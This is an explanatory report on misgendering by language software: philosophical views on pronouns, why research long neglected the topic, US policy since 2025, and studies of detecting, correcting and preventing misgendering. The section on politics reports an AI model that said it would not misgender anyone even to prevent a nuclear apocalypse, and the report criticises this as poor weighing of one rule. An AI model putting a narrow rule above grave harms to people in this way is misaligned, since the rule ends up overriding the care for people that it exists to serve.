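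Dembroff and Wodak also give reasons for their wider proposal to drop "he" and "she" from English. If men and women keep their own pronouns and everyone else shares one, the language treats nonbinary identities as less important. A separate pronoun for every identity would be too much to learn, since New York City recognised 31 identities. Gendered pronouns also force some people to either reveal their gender or mislead others about it, and they encourage the belief that men and women are different by nature. Opponents of the proposal can still accept the other four reasons, which concern pronouns that deny someone's gender.

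The philosopher Anca Gheaus gives a different explanation in *What is the wrong of misgendering?*, a post on Justice Everywhere. Gheaus argues that being a man or a woman in the social sense is a role with its own rules, and that it is wrong to hold anyone to those rules. Misgendering adds a second wrong because it imposes a role that the person particularly rejects. On this view, Marsh has a strong claim not to be treated as a man, but no claim to be treated as a woman. A reader objected in the comments that "woman" ordinarily refers to an adult female and imposes no role on her. Gheaus agreed that people often use the word that way, but replied that changing a definition wouldn't make the social rules disappear.

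### The view that pronouns report sex

Byrne (2023), in *Pronoun Problems*, makes a more detailed case that "he" and "she" convey sex. If someone points at a stallion or a man and says "She is in the field", a listener can correct them. English has no special "she" for humans, so Byrne concludes that the word conveys sex for people just as it does for horses.

Byrne applies this to Tom, a fictional trans man with a beard and a deep voice whose colleagues mostly don't know that he is transgender. In Byrne's view, Tom's medical treatment hasn't changed his sex, so "she" would convey something true about him. Byrne calls "she" Tom's "linguistically correct" pronoun and "he" his courtesy pronoun, and avoids the word "misgendering" because it sounds like a factual mistake.

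Byrne thinks calling Tom "she" is sometimes wrong. Doing so at work, for example, would be cruel and would invade Tom's privacy. The harder case involves two close friends who already know Tom's history and call him "she" while talking privately about what testosterone does to female bodies, because they are worried about his health. Byrne sees no reason to think they have wronged Tom, since they aren't revealing a secret or trying to humiliate him, and in Byrne's view what they convey is true.

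This is a serious challenge to the claim that misgendering always expresses disrespect. Byrne also disputes the argument about access, pointing out that a person's sex doesn't settle which room they may use, since a father may take his small daughter into the men's toilets. So "he" doesn't strictly imply that Marsh must stay out of the women's changing room. But listeners may still draw that conclusion, and Webb's question "Is he going to use the women's changing room?" makes that more likely.

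Byrne adds that people can't properly debate whether trans women should compete in women's weightlifting without referring to their sex. This is a reason to let people discuss sex openly, but a weaker reason to use "he", because a speaker can explain how male puberty affects strength and still call a particular athlete "she".

Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg, in *Pronouns and Gender*, question whether English has a settled rule about whether pronouns follow sex or gender. Most speakers probably don't distinguish sharply between the two, and until recently few had to decide which one a pronoun follows. Some people may use "she" according to sex and others according to gender, and many may have no fixed rule. If so, calling Marsh "he" doesn't break the rules of English, but Byrne can't call it the correct pronoun either. The comparison with horses doesn't settle the question, because a pronoun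 could follow sex for animals, which have no gender identity, and gender for people.

Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg argue that the choice of pronoun can be objectionable even without a rule. They draw on an explanation of why slurs offend. If a speaker could easily have said "eggplant" but says "aubergine", listeners will guess that the speaker is British. Similarly, someone who knows that Marsh uses "she" and still chooses "he" reveals something about their attitude to her. The inference works only if the speaker could easily have chosen the other word, so it applies to Webb's posts but not to an old friend's slip. It also doesn't apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no attitude to reveal.

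### Courtesy and conscience

Some people regard pronoun use as a matter of conscience. Byrne describes using a courtesy pronoun as joining a kind of pretence, which a speaker may sometimes have good reason to refuse. The philosopher Kathleen Stock uses courtesy pronouns by default but, as Byrne reports, makes an exception for "trans women who assault or aggress women". The feminist writer Sheila Jeffreys refuses to use them more generally, because she considers "she" a term of respect for people who have survived subordination as women.

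Byrne also gives the example of the writer Christine Benvenuto, whose spouse came out as a transgender woman after more than twenty years of marriage. Benvenuto kept writing "he" because she couldn't think of her former partner any other way, so it would be hard to infer contempt from that choice.

Employers have to deal with such refusals. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg report that Nicholas Meriwether, a professor at an Ohio university, refused to use a student's preferred pronouns and received $400,000 in a settlement with the university in 2022. The settlement ended the dispute but did not establish who was morally right.

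One objection to Stock's exception is that it turns a pronoun into a reward for good behaviour. Nobody calls a violent woman "he" if she isn't transgender. Stock could answer that "she" is accurate for that woman but a courtesy for a trans woman, so only the trans woman can lose it. But if the disrespect extends to others who share the trans woman's identity, as Dembroff and Wodak argue, then withdrawing the courtesy from an attacker also affects Marsh, who has attacked nobody.

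Kapusta objects to calling Laura a woman out of courtesy while believing that she isn't one. This would be "merely a pitying concession", and it would still mean not taking her word about who she is. That is a real limit of polite language. But Kapusta is also asking for something about what people believe, and an editor or a platform can enforce rules only about what people write.

Dembroff and Wodak's distinction between denying someone's gender and merely not affirming it allows a partial compromise. A colleague who can't sincerely call Marsh "she" could write "Marsh" or "Dr Marsh". This works well in a short email, but in a long biography readers would notice the missing pronouns. If the colleague avoids them only for transgender people, McNamarah's complaint about "unpronouning" applies.

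### Factual error, insult or erasure?

Stock has also said that "it's not hate speech to say males can't be women". A hate speech researcher, replying on the Cambridge Blog, found that misgendering and denying people's gender resemble recognised hate speech in some important ways. This does not mean that all misgendering is hate speech, and some of the examples in the table are plainly not hateful.

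| Text | Misgendering? | Factual error? | Insult? | Erasure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typing error turns Webb into "she" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot changes Vance's "they" to "she" | Yes | It adds a claim that the website doesn't support | Not intended | Yes, if you accept the background conditions |
| Webb knows Marsh's pronouns but calls her "he" | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Yes, if you accept the background conditions |
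| A programme leaves out only Vance's pronouns | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |

Whether Webb's "he" is a factual error depends on what the pronoun means. It is false of Marsh if it conveys gender, but not necessarily if Byrne is right that it conveys sex. Related statements such as "Marsh identifies as a man" or "Marsh uses he/him pronouns" are false on either view.

The chatbot's "she" is also a mistake on either view, because the website doesn't mention Vance's gender or sex. A fact-checker could mark it as unsupported without deciding what pronouns mean. Checking a text about Marsh would be harder if the source gave both her current pronouns and her sex at birth.

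Anyone who classifies such texts should therefore record the mismatch separately from the other labels. Calling a text an insult requires further evidence, for example that the writer knew the right word and could easily have used it. A researcher who labels a text erasure has to name the pattern it repeats, so that people who don't think the pattern is unjust can see what they are rejecting. Hossain and colleagues' phrase may fit Webb's posts about Marsh, but a dataset that applied it to every mismatch would also record an old friend's "Peter's draft is attached" as a toxic act.

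## Why has research paid it so little attention?

Before 2020, researchers working on language software hardly studied misgendering. Most used data and methods that allowed for only two genders, and some gave this as their reason for leaving out people of other genders. Interest has grown a lot since 2021, though most of the new work tests how models handle English pronouns.

### Is the claim still true?

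In 2024, Hossain and colleagues described "a notable lack of research" on combating misgendering, meaning research on finding and correcting it, which had barely begun. The broader claim that the field overlooked gender-diverse people rests mainly on three tallies of how researchers treated gender.

For *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes read 58 papers from 1995 to 2017 on automatic gender recognition from photographs. Nearly all treated gender as having two categories, 72% treated it as unchangeable and 60% as something visible in the body. Many of the remaining papers never discussed these last two points, so the lower figures don't show that their researchers were more open-minded. One research team wrote of a photograph labelled female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes also read 12 papers by human-computer interaction researchers who had used such software, mostly to study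 social networks. None mentioned transgender people.

Cao and Daumé adapted this approach to language. They randomly sampled about 150 papers that mention "gender" from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Many dealt only with grammatical gender, so the percentages come from the smaller number that dealt with people's gender. Two of the papers that assumed gender is binary were Daumé's own.

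*Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) covers only papers on gender bias, whose authors had more reason than most to think about gender. It reviews 126 papers collected in mid-2020 and a later random sample of 50 from papers published in 2020 and 2021.

| Count | Papers | Treated gender as two categories | Went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyes, gender recognition | 58 | 94.8% | Not counted |
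| Cao and Daumé, all papers on people's gender | 84 | 92.8% | 2 of 56 considered neopronouns or "they" for a particular person |
| Cao and Daumé, coreference papers only | 18 | 94.4% | 1 of 14 considered them |
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 | 93.6% | 1 included trans people in theory and method |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 | 82% | 7 did |

The improvement between the last two rows is encouraging but small. Of the 50 newer papers, 41 used two categories, compared with the 47 or so expected at the earlier rate. Hafner and colleagues give "over 93%" for all 176 papers, but that figure applies only to the first round. The share for both rounds together is about 90%.

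None of the three counts measured how many papers were about misgendering. A researcher could use only two gender categories and still study how often programs call trans women "he", while another could include nonbinary people without mentioning misgendering. But the counts are good evidence that most researchers worked in a way that made misgendering easy to miss.

Later surveys show some change. *From language to algorithm* (Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira, 2024) found that 7 of 50 papers on facial and gender recognition considered trans and nonbinary people. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) reported on 86 papers in the ACL Anthology that deal explicitly with LGBTQ people, 25 of them about pronouns. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) examined 304 papers on gender bias, up to June 2021. These last two surveys chose papers differently, but gender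 bias, the older and more general topic, has clearly still received much more research. That research is also growing. The *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025) record 58 submissions and describe a significant increase in engagement.

At least a dozen studies since 2021 have measured or tried to explain misgendering by language software, including MISGENDERED, TANGO, RUFF and ProText. Researchers therefore no longer neglect the question of whether a model can use a stated English pronoun, but they still pay little attention to deadnames, private individuals and misgendering in other languages. They also find faults more often than they fix them. Weber and colleagues classified only two of their 86 papers as work on reducing bias in language models.

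Research on speech is further behind. *Beyond the binary* (2024) found that 107 papers at Interspeech, a large annual conference on speech technology, analysed sex or gender between 2013 and 2023. The conference accepted an average of more than 750 papers a year in the middle of that period.

### Reasons that researchers give in their own papers

#### Gender as two fixed values

Devinney and colleagues quote several researchers who explained why they used two genders. One pair did so "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that this was not a rejection of nonbinary gender. Another team said it would "follow the literature". Following earlier work is the best-documented explanation because researchers stated it themselves. It also helps to explain why the habit lasted, since the next team could use each new two-gender dataset as the same excuse.

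Besides leaving some people out, such a dataset can mislabel others. According to Cao and Daumé, researchers often looked up a person's gender by their name, or collected someone's old posts and assumed that their gender had not changed since. Suppose a test includes Helen Marsh's 2016 paper and labels its author male because the name on it is Peter. A program would gain a point for writing "his method" and lose one for writing "her method". The test would then reward misgendering, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

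Researchers overlooked people like Marsh because they took gender from names, faces or old records. Marsh is a woman, so even a dataset with only "man" and "woman" could have described her correctly if its makers had asked her. Researchers overlooked Noor Vance, who is nonbinary, because the datasets had no nonbinary category.

Self-descriptions were sometimes available. Keyes describes researchers who checked a face recognition program against what Twitter users wrote about themselves. Of the 2,433 users who used words such as "wife" or "mom", the program classified 82% as female, and of the 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "dad", it classified 86% as male. It failed to match the self-description of roughly one person in six. The researchers still treated gender as binary and didn't question whether they should infer it from faces.

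#### Comparing men with women

Research on gender bias grew out of concern about sexism, so its standard methods compare men with women. In the survey by Devinney and colleagues, 72 of the 176 papers compared how accurately a program handled the two groups, and only two measured erasure.

Some methods of measuring gender bias only cover men and women. One uses the lists of numbers that programs such as GloVe assign to words. Researchers subtract the numbers for "he" from those for "she" to get a direction, then measure how far words such as "nurse" and "engineer" lie along it. A word near the "she" end counts as biased towards women. The pronoun "xe" belongs at neither end. Two teams tried to add singular "they" to their experiments, but the programs tended to treat it as a plural, so the results weren't comparable with those for "he" and "she".

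Other choices built an assumption about bodies into the method. A well-known study of word associations classed "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as appropriate and designed its correction for bias to preserve the link. The link holds for most patients, but not for a trans man with ovarian cancer. Devinney and colleagues also found papers that dismissed "he gave birth" as "meaningless" or "nonsensical", although some trans men give birth.

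A comparison of men with women can also hide misgendering completely. Suppose a program chooses pronouns for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 20 people in each group are transgender. If it gets every cisgender person right and every transgender person wrong, it is 98% accurate for both groups, and the comparison shows no difference.

| Group | People | Misgendered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
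| Men | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Transgender people | 40 | 40 | 100% |

A researcher who compares the first two rows will report no gender bias at all.

An obvious defence of the older approach is that women are half the population, so bias against them affects far more people, and that every program makes some mistakes. Keyes expected a similar defence of gender recognition and replied that an error rate that falls mostly on one group is discrimination. That is a good reason to measure the third row separately, but it doesn't show that researchers were wrong to begin with women, and people with limited time will usually start with the largest group.

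Specialisation may have prolonged the lack of research. Hafner and colleagues observe that most papers labelled "gender bias" research compare cisgender men and women, while work on everyone else is published separately as research on LGBTQ bias. A researcher who reads only the first kind of paper could easily assume that others are studying misgendering.

#### Too few examples

One team whose work Devinney and colleagues surveyed wrote that it couldn't find "sufficient examples of ze/zir or other non-binary pronouns" in its data. Devinney and colleagues had the same trouble in their own study of news articles, where they searched for a category of people who were gendered but neither men nor women, and mostly found groups of men and women together.

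Editors cause some of this scarcity. Cao and Daumé had difficulty collecting natural text because many publications didn't allow gender-inclusive language, or had only recently begun to. The Associated Press's advice against neopronouns probably makes them scarcer in news. If reporters avoid "xe", news archives won't contain it, and researchers who use those archives may conclude that there is nothing to study.

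Devinney and colleagues got around this problem by switching to a collection of text with enough nonbinary people in it. Cao and Daumé did so by assembling 95 documents from Wikipedia articles about nonbinary people, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction, which they used with the writers' permission. In these documents, 35% of the pronouns were "they" and 18% were neopronouns. Cao and Daumé tested five coreference programs on them. The programs recognised at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she" as pronouns, about 90% of "they" and 13% of neopronouns. Two of the programs recognised no neopronouns.

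So a lack of examples slowed the work but didn't make it impossible. It also can't explain why researchers ignored trans women and trans men who use "she" and "he", since both words are common in text.

#### Privacy

A file that records thousands of people's genders, pronouns and deadnames would help researchers detect misgendering, but it would also help anyone who wanted to harass those people. Respondents to Hossain and colleagues' survey worried about outing, profiling and stolen data, and the researchers limited their dataset to public figures, citing these risks.

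Speech researchers have the same difficulty. Weber and colleagues point out that existing collections of recordings may well include LGBTQ speakers, but publishing labels that identify them would put their privacy at risk. Some people also object to being labelled at all, however secure the file is, and may leave the gender question on a form blank because they don't want an institution to classify them.

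Researchers have cited privacy as a reason for studying celebrities instead of ordinary people. Privacy explains the general lack of research less well, because researchers can test models on invented people, as MISGENDERED and RUFF do, without collecting anyone's data.

### Explanations with less evidence behind them

#### Toxicity and fact-checking

Hossain and colleagues write that research on toxicity and on factual accuracy has largely ignored misgendering. They cite one paper from each field, which illustrates the claim but isn't enough to establish it. They don't investigate why the research has ignored misgendering.

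Toxicity research has probably neglected misgendering because of how researchers set up the task. They show paid annotators a comment and ask whether it is abusive. An annotator who doesn't know Marsh has no reason to object to "his", so a classifier trained on those labels learns to detect hostile wording.

Researchers who did study LGBTQ people and toxicity were dealing with a different problem, which is that classifiers often flag harmless posts because they contain words such as "gay", "trans" or "queer". *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that popular word lists for inappropriate language don't separate insulting terms for LGBTQ people from neutral ones. Weber and colleagues count 12 papers on this and related problems with identity terms and slurs. They add that the same classifiers typically miss hostile arguments about trans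 people that avoid slurs. Only 3 of the 15 papers they reviewed on detecting hate speech and toxicity involved LGBTQ people in the work. If more had, people who had been misgendered online might have raised the subject.

The explanation for fact-checking is more speculative. Programs that check facts often split a text into separate claims and look for evidence about each. They might split "Marsh presented his findings in Leeds on Tuesday" into the claims that she presented findings, that she did so in Leeds and that she did so on Tuesday. "His" doesn't yield a claim, because the sentence takes Marsh's gender for granted. A researcher could add the claim "Marsh uses he/him pronouns", but would need a reliable record of her pronouns to check it. Some researchers may also have avoided the subject because people disagree about whether a pronoun states a fact about gender, a fact about sex or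 no fact at all, though nobody appears to have asked researchers about this.

#### Small surveys

Surveys of gender-diverse people about language software have been very small. Hossain and colleagues had 33 respondents and defend that number by citing two similar studies with 19 and 35. These sample sizes don't by themselves show that the groups are too small and too hard to reach.

Volunteers can clearly be found for other surveys, however, even if they don't represent everyone. The Gender Census has asked people outside the categories of man and woman about their pronouns, titles and identity words every year since 2015. The American study of identity documents had answers from more than 22,000 people.

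The software surveys were small partly because of how the researchers recruited participants. Hossain and colleagues advertised through social media and two organisations, Queer in AI and the International Society of Non-binary Scientists. Dev and colleagues wanted nonbinary people who already knew about AI, which excluded most of the population. A larger survey would have needed more money and time, and perhaps a partner with a long mailing list. The size of these surveys therefore depended more on how much researchers invested in them than on how many people they could have reached.

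#### English

In the first round of the survey by Devinney and colleagues, 82.5% of papers dealt only with English. In the second, 42% dealt with other languages. Among the 86 papers in *Queer NLP*, 77% covered English, 17% German and 12% Italian. The papers covered 35 languages, but 20 appeared in only one paper each. Of the papers on translation, all but one included English in every language pair.

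This explains why so little is known about misgendering in Czech or Hebrew, but not why researchers neglected it in English. It may have contributed indirectly, though, because an English sentence often contains only one gendered word, which can make misgendering look like a minor problem with pronouns. Researchers who began with French, where one wrong guess affects many more words, might have taken it more seriously.

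The figures also overstate the dominance of English. Weber and colleagues searched one archive with English keywords and acknowledge that workshops in Spain, Italy and Brazil publish work that the archive lacks. In a Spanish shared task, teams competed on the same data to build programs that detect hopeful messages about LGBTQ people. The task produced 8 papers in 2023, and a second edition, half of it on the same subject, produced 16 in 2024. Weber and colleagues say researchers have hardly studied that topic in English.

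#### Who does the research

Keyes, who is trans, wrote in 2018 of knowing only one other trans researcher when entering human-computer interaction research. If hardly anyone in a laboratory has been misgendered, nobody there may think to test for it.

One detail in Cao and Daumé's paper fits this idea. They labelled the places in their 95 documents where a text misgenders or deadnames someone, which few people had done before. In a footnote, they thank an anonymous reader of a draft for suggesting it. Even two researchers writing about trans people and pronouns labelled misgendering only after someone else brought it up.

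The recent growth also depends on a few people. Sunipa Dev worked on the 2021 survey of nonbinary people, on MISGENDERED and on the 2024 dataset. Vagrant Gautam worked on RUFF, its German successor and *Queer NLP*. *Queer NLP* has 19 authors, all of whom list Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ researchers, among their affiliations. This suggests that research on the subject advances when people with a personal or political interest in it enter the field, and that it could stall if a few of them left.

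This explanation is plausible but unproven. To test it, someone would have to compare what gender-diverse researchers and their colleagues choose to study, which would require recording researchers' genders and raise privacy problems. Cisgender researchers have also done some of the research on misgendering, and a trans researcher may prefer to study something else.

#### Timing

Changes in language software probably mattered too. A program that sorts emails or tags nouns rarely refers to anyone. When chatbots began writing biographies and summaries for millions of people, they had to choose a pronoun in almost every paragraph, and users could see the mistakes. The first large test of misgendering appeared in 2023, soon after chatbots became popular. But this can't be the whole explanation, because translation programs had been choosing pronouns for decades.

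### Politics and money since 2025

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in an online archive of AI policy, explains that agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output. The order allows for technical limits and makes exceptions for national security.

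The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* gives misgendering as one of its three examples of what has gone wrong. It reports that an unnamed AI model answered that a user should not misgender anyone "even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse" (Federal Register, 2025). The other two examples are a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures and one that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people.

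The order's supporters see it as a matter of accuracy and public money. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to other customers, but has a duty not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The conservative activist Christopher Rufo welcomed it in a post quoted in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025), and the blog denied in advance that Trump was trying to censor AI. People who believe that "he" and "she" refer to sex have a further reason to support the order. In their view, a model that calls Marsh "she" repeats something false, and taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for it.

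The nuclear example is a fair criticism of that model. Someone can believe that misgendering is a serious wrong and still think that preventing a nuclear war clearly matters more. But the fault lies in how the model weighed one rule against everything else, which has little bearing on ordinary cases. If an official asks a chatbot to summarise a letter that calls Marsh "she" and the summary calls her "he", the summary misreports the letter, whatever the official thinks about gender.

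The order can't explain any neglect before July 2025, and it regulates purchases, not research. It might still discourage research inside companies, because a developer that wants government contracts could decide that work on misgendering isn't worth the risk of an official calling it ideological. This is a guess, and the order's wording doesn't forbid developers from measuring whether a model copies pronouns correctly.

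Cuts to research grants are a more direct threat. In an earlier order, signed on 20 January 2025, Trump told agencies to make sure that federal grants didn't promote what the order called "gender ideology". The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, then cancelled hundreds of grants, including many on the health of LGBTQ people. In letters to researchers, it described studies of gender identity as often unscientific, with little return on the money, and accused many of them of ignoring biological realities. Trump also argued in the January order that replacing sex with gender identity in law and policy harms women's safety and dignity. Supporters who accept these points think the cuts correct research that had taken one side's assumptions for granted. A federal judge ruled against many of the cancellations in June 2025, but in August the Supreme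 Court allowed them to go ahead while the case continued.

Critics can answer that a funder who doubts the quality of this research could demand better studies instead of cancelling existing ones. The main weakness in the evidence on harm is that too few studies follow the same people over time. Such studies are expensive, so more funding could fix this.

Tests of language models are cheaper and depend less on American grants. Devinney and colleagues worked in Sweden, Hafner and colleagues worked in Britain, and *Do They Understand Them?* came from Australia. Liu and colleagues had support from Microsoft Research and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Studies of misgendering by language models continued to appear in 2026, although some may have begun before the cuts.

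## Can software find and correct misgendering, and should it?

Software can find most misgendering if it knows the person's name and pronouns, but in the main test so far, the best program also flagged a lot of text that didn't misgender anyone. That test dates from 2024, and today's models would probably do better. Gender-diverse people disagree about whether a program should change what people write, and more accurate detection wouldn't settle that question.

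### What 33 people wanted

Hossain and colleagues began their 2024 study by asking 33 gender-diverse adults in the United States what such software should do. Twenty-seven identified as nonbinary and 7 as trans women, with some overlap. Thirty-one used "they", 14 used "she" and only 2 used "he", so the survey provides little evidence about what trans men want.

Most respondents had been misgendered on social media, and about a quarter in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text. A few also mentioned academic presentations and website profiles.

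More than three-quarters of the 33 participants wanted software to detect misgendering, whatever kind of text it appeared in. About two-thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media. Slightly more than half favoured hiding or deleting such posts, though that difference may come down to one or two people.

Their written comments help to explain the split. Some wanted detection only, so that they could read the original words and interpret them for themselves. Some would hide misgendering used to make a political point, and correct any other misgendering. Others cared more about the source, and would correct official texts such as journals and biographies, or only text written by AI, but leave people's own posts alone.

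### The task and the texts

Hossain and colleagues used these answers to design a two-step task. A program receives a text and a gender profile, which for Helen Marsh would list her current name, "she/her", feminine terms and her deadname. It first checks whether the text misgenders her. If it does, and if editing that kind of text is appropriate, the program rewrites it. The researchers applied only the first step to social media, because of the worries about free speech, and both steps to text written by language models.

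Their dataset has 3,790 items about 30 public figures.

| Source | Items | Items that misgender the person |
|---|---|---|
| X posts | 1,199 | 81 |
| YouTube comments | 1,559 | 342 |
| Text written by language models | 1,032 | 263 |

The published count for YouTube is 352, but only 342 fits the total and the reported scores.

The researchers wrote the prompts for the third row to produce difficult sentences, so the row doesn't show how often models misgender people by themselves. Some prompts asked for a short biography centred on a man in a woman's life, or on a woman in a man's life, so that the text would contain many gendered words about someone other than its subject. Others asked for a sentence whose writer once thought of the person as a man but no longer does, or for a misspelled gendered word.

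The task was simpler than real use because the researchers removed texts that turned out to be about someone else. A checker in real use would first have to work out which Marsh a post is about. The scores also depend partly on guesses, because the accepted gendered terms in the profiles were inferred from pronouns.

The instructions to annotators also excluded wrong words that refer only to someone's past. "As a boy, Marsh collected fossils" would therefore count as correct, even if Marsh hated being described that way.

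### How to read the scores

The researchers gave five language models the profile, written instructions and five worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its published percentages for X posts correspond to these counts:

| | Post misgenders the person | Post doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 flags it | 61 | 53 | 114 |
| GPT-4 doesn't flag it | 20 | 1,065 | 1,085 |
| Total | 81 | 1,118 | 1,199 |

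Precision is the share of flagged posts that misgender the person, here 61 of 114, or 53.5%. Recall is the share of misgendering posts that the program flags, here 61 of 81, or 75.3%. A program can get perfect recall by flagging everything and can often get high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, so researchers usually report both.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the mistakes. For GPT-4 this is 122 / (122 + 53 + 20), or 62.6%.

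Accuracy, the share of all posts that a program classifies correctly, is much less useful here. GPT-4's accuracy was 93.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 1,118 of the 1,199 posts, or 93.2%.

The next table gives F1 scores for each method. The last row, calculated from the counts in the dataset, shows what a program would score if it flagged every item.

| Method | X posts | YouTube comments | Model-written text |
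|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.6 | 85.3 | 55.9 |
| PaLM | 46.3 | 72.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2 | 19.2 | 51.9 | 44.3 |
| Mixtral | 15.0 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| Gemma | 9.3 | 12.2 | 17.3 |
| Word lists | 36.7 | 72.6 | 46.9 |
| Word lists with coreference | 35.1 | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Flagging everything | 12.7 | 36.0 | 40.6 |

GPT-4 scored much higher on YouTube than on X, even though it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the harmless YouTube comments and only 4.7% of the harmless X posts. Misgendering was about three times as common on YouTube, so a larger share of GPT-4's flags were correct. It also caught more of the misgendering there (90.6%).

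If such a program is run on ordinary posts, where misgendering may be rare, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose 100,000 posts mention people with gender profiles and 100 of those posts misgender someone. A program with GPT-4's error rates on X would find about 75 of the 100 and wrongly flag around 4,700 others, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flags would be right. Nobody knows how often posts misgender private individuals, but the rate could easily be as low as 1 in 1,000 for someone whose friends and colleagues mostly get her pronouns right.

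On the model-written text, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 284 of the 769 harmless sentences. Its accuracy was 67.5%, worse than the 74.5% a program would get by flagging nothing, though the researchers chose these sentences to be hard.

### What the programs got wrong

The simplest method flags any text that contains the person's deadname, or a pronoun or gendered term that the profile rules out. It caught 78 of the 81 misgendering X posts but wrongly flagged 266 others. For example, it would flag a post about Marsh and her brother because of the word "brother".

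A more careful version flagged a wrong pronoun or gendered term only if a coreference program linked it to the person. This version raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the X posts that misgendered someone, because the coreference program often failed to make the link.

GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake less often. It failed to flag one post that used "he" for someone who uses "they", explaining that the post contained no masculine or feminine words for that person. It also wrongly flagged quotations, questions and descriptions of former beliefs. For example, it could flag a sentence like "I used to think of Marsh as a man, but I don't any more".

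These are failures of reading comprehension, and language models have improved a lot since. In the 2025 study *Do They Understand Them?*, the best chatbots almost always chose the right pronoun, which suggests that the 2024 scores are mostly out of date. But filling a gap with the right pronoun is easier than deciding whether a stranger's sarcastic post misgenders someone, so a model that does the first well may still fail at the second.

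The toxicity classifier failed for a different reason. Hossain and colleagues used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that many websites relied on, and counted any text with a toxicity score above 0.75 as misgendering. It caught 2 of the 81 X posts, about 12 of the 342 YouTube comments and none of the 263 model-written texts. The few texts it caught also contained other abuse. It missed a comment about a trans man that read only "It's a she!!"

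Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity did somewhat better on social media, with an F1 of 23.0 on X and 28.5 on YouTube, but it also missed all the misgendering in model-written text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they relied too heavily on words that name a group, and a wrong pronoun doesn't name a group.

Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are replacing classifiers of this kind with language models that follow a written policy. A developer can at least give such a model a gender profile along with the policy, whereas Perspective had no way to use a profile.

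### Correcting the text

For the second step, Hossain and colleagues took the model-written texts that contained misgendering and had two programs rewrite them. Human judges then checked whether each edit had removed the misgendering and whether it had changed anything else unnecessarily.

| Editor | Misgendering corrected | Unnecessary edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 4.6% |
| Rule-based program | 78.7% | 28.1% |

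The rule-based program replaces the deadname with the current name and the wrong pronoun with the matching form of the right one, adjusting the verb if "they" is involved. It then swaps other gendered terms for their counterparts, such as "girl" for "boy". Because it ignores the meaning of the sentence, it can introduce misgendering. Given "Some people think of Marsh as a man, but I do not agree", it would change "man" to "woman", and the sentence would then deny that Marsh is a woman. The researchers found an edit with this fault.

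GPT-4 avoided that problem, but some of its unnecessary edits were large. It added an invented sentence about one actor's friendship with a co-star. In another text, the wrong "she" referred to a figure in an artist's work, and GPT-4 replaced the figure with the artist.

The 97% correction rate applies only to texts that people had already identified as misgendering. In practice GPT-4 would have to find them first, and it found 80.6% of them. If it corrected 97% of those, it would fix about 78% of the misgendering overall. It would also be told to correct the 284 harmless sentences it had wrongly flagged, and the study didn't measure what it would do to those.

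An editing program can also misgender other people mentioned in the text. When Kotek and colleagues had models rewrite short messages, one model used "his" for an unnamed writer who had been to the barber. They propose comparing the gendered words before and after a rewrite and rejecting any that the original doesn't justify. A program that corrects Marsh's pronouns could make the same comparison for everyone else in the text.

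### Preventing misgendering instead

A developer can also try to prevent a model from misgendering people. Sitaram and colleagues wrote "guardrails" for 42 languages and dialects. These are instructions that a developer adds to the model's prompt, such as advice on when to use neutral nouns.

The researchers started from Microsoft's style guides and asked native speakers to rate their agreement with the advice from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 4.2 overall, 4.7 for English and 3.4 for Hebrew. A Croatian speaker compared the whole project to trying "to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". German speakers disagreed about writing an asterisk inside a noun to include everyone, as in *Kolleg\*innen* for colleagues, so the final German guardrail recommends the asterisk only if the user has already used it.

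The team then had GPT-4o summarise 20 invented meetings in each language, with and without the guardrails. Native speakers judged the summaries in 27 of the languages.

| | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that assume a gender nobody mentioned | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries that contradict a known gender | 26% | 14% |
| Average quality (0 to 2) | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The guardrails made guesses rarer in 96% of the languages, but contradictions rarer in only 54%. This may be because the model contradicts a known gender when it mixes people up, which advice about neutral nouns won't fix. Even so, the guardrails nearly halved the contradictions without making the summaries worse, which is a good result for a few lines in a prompt.

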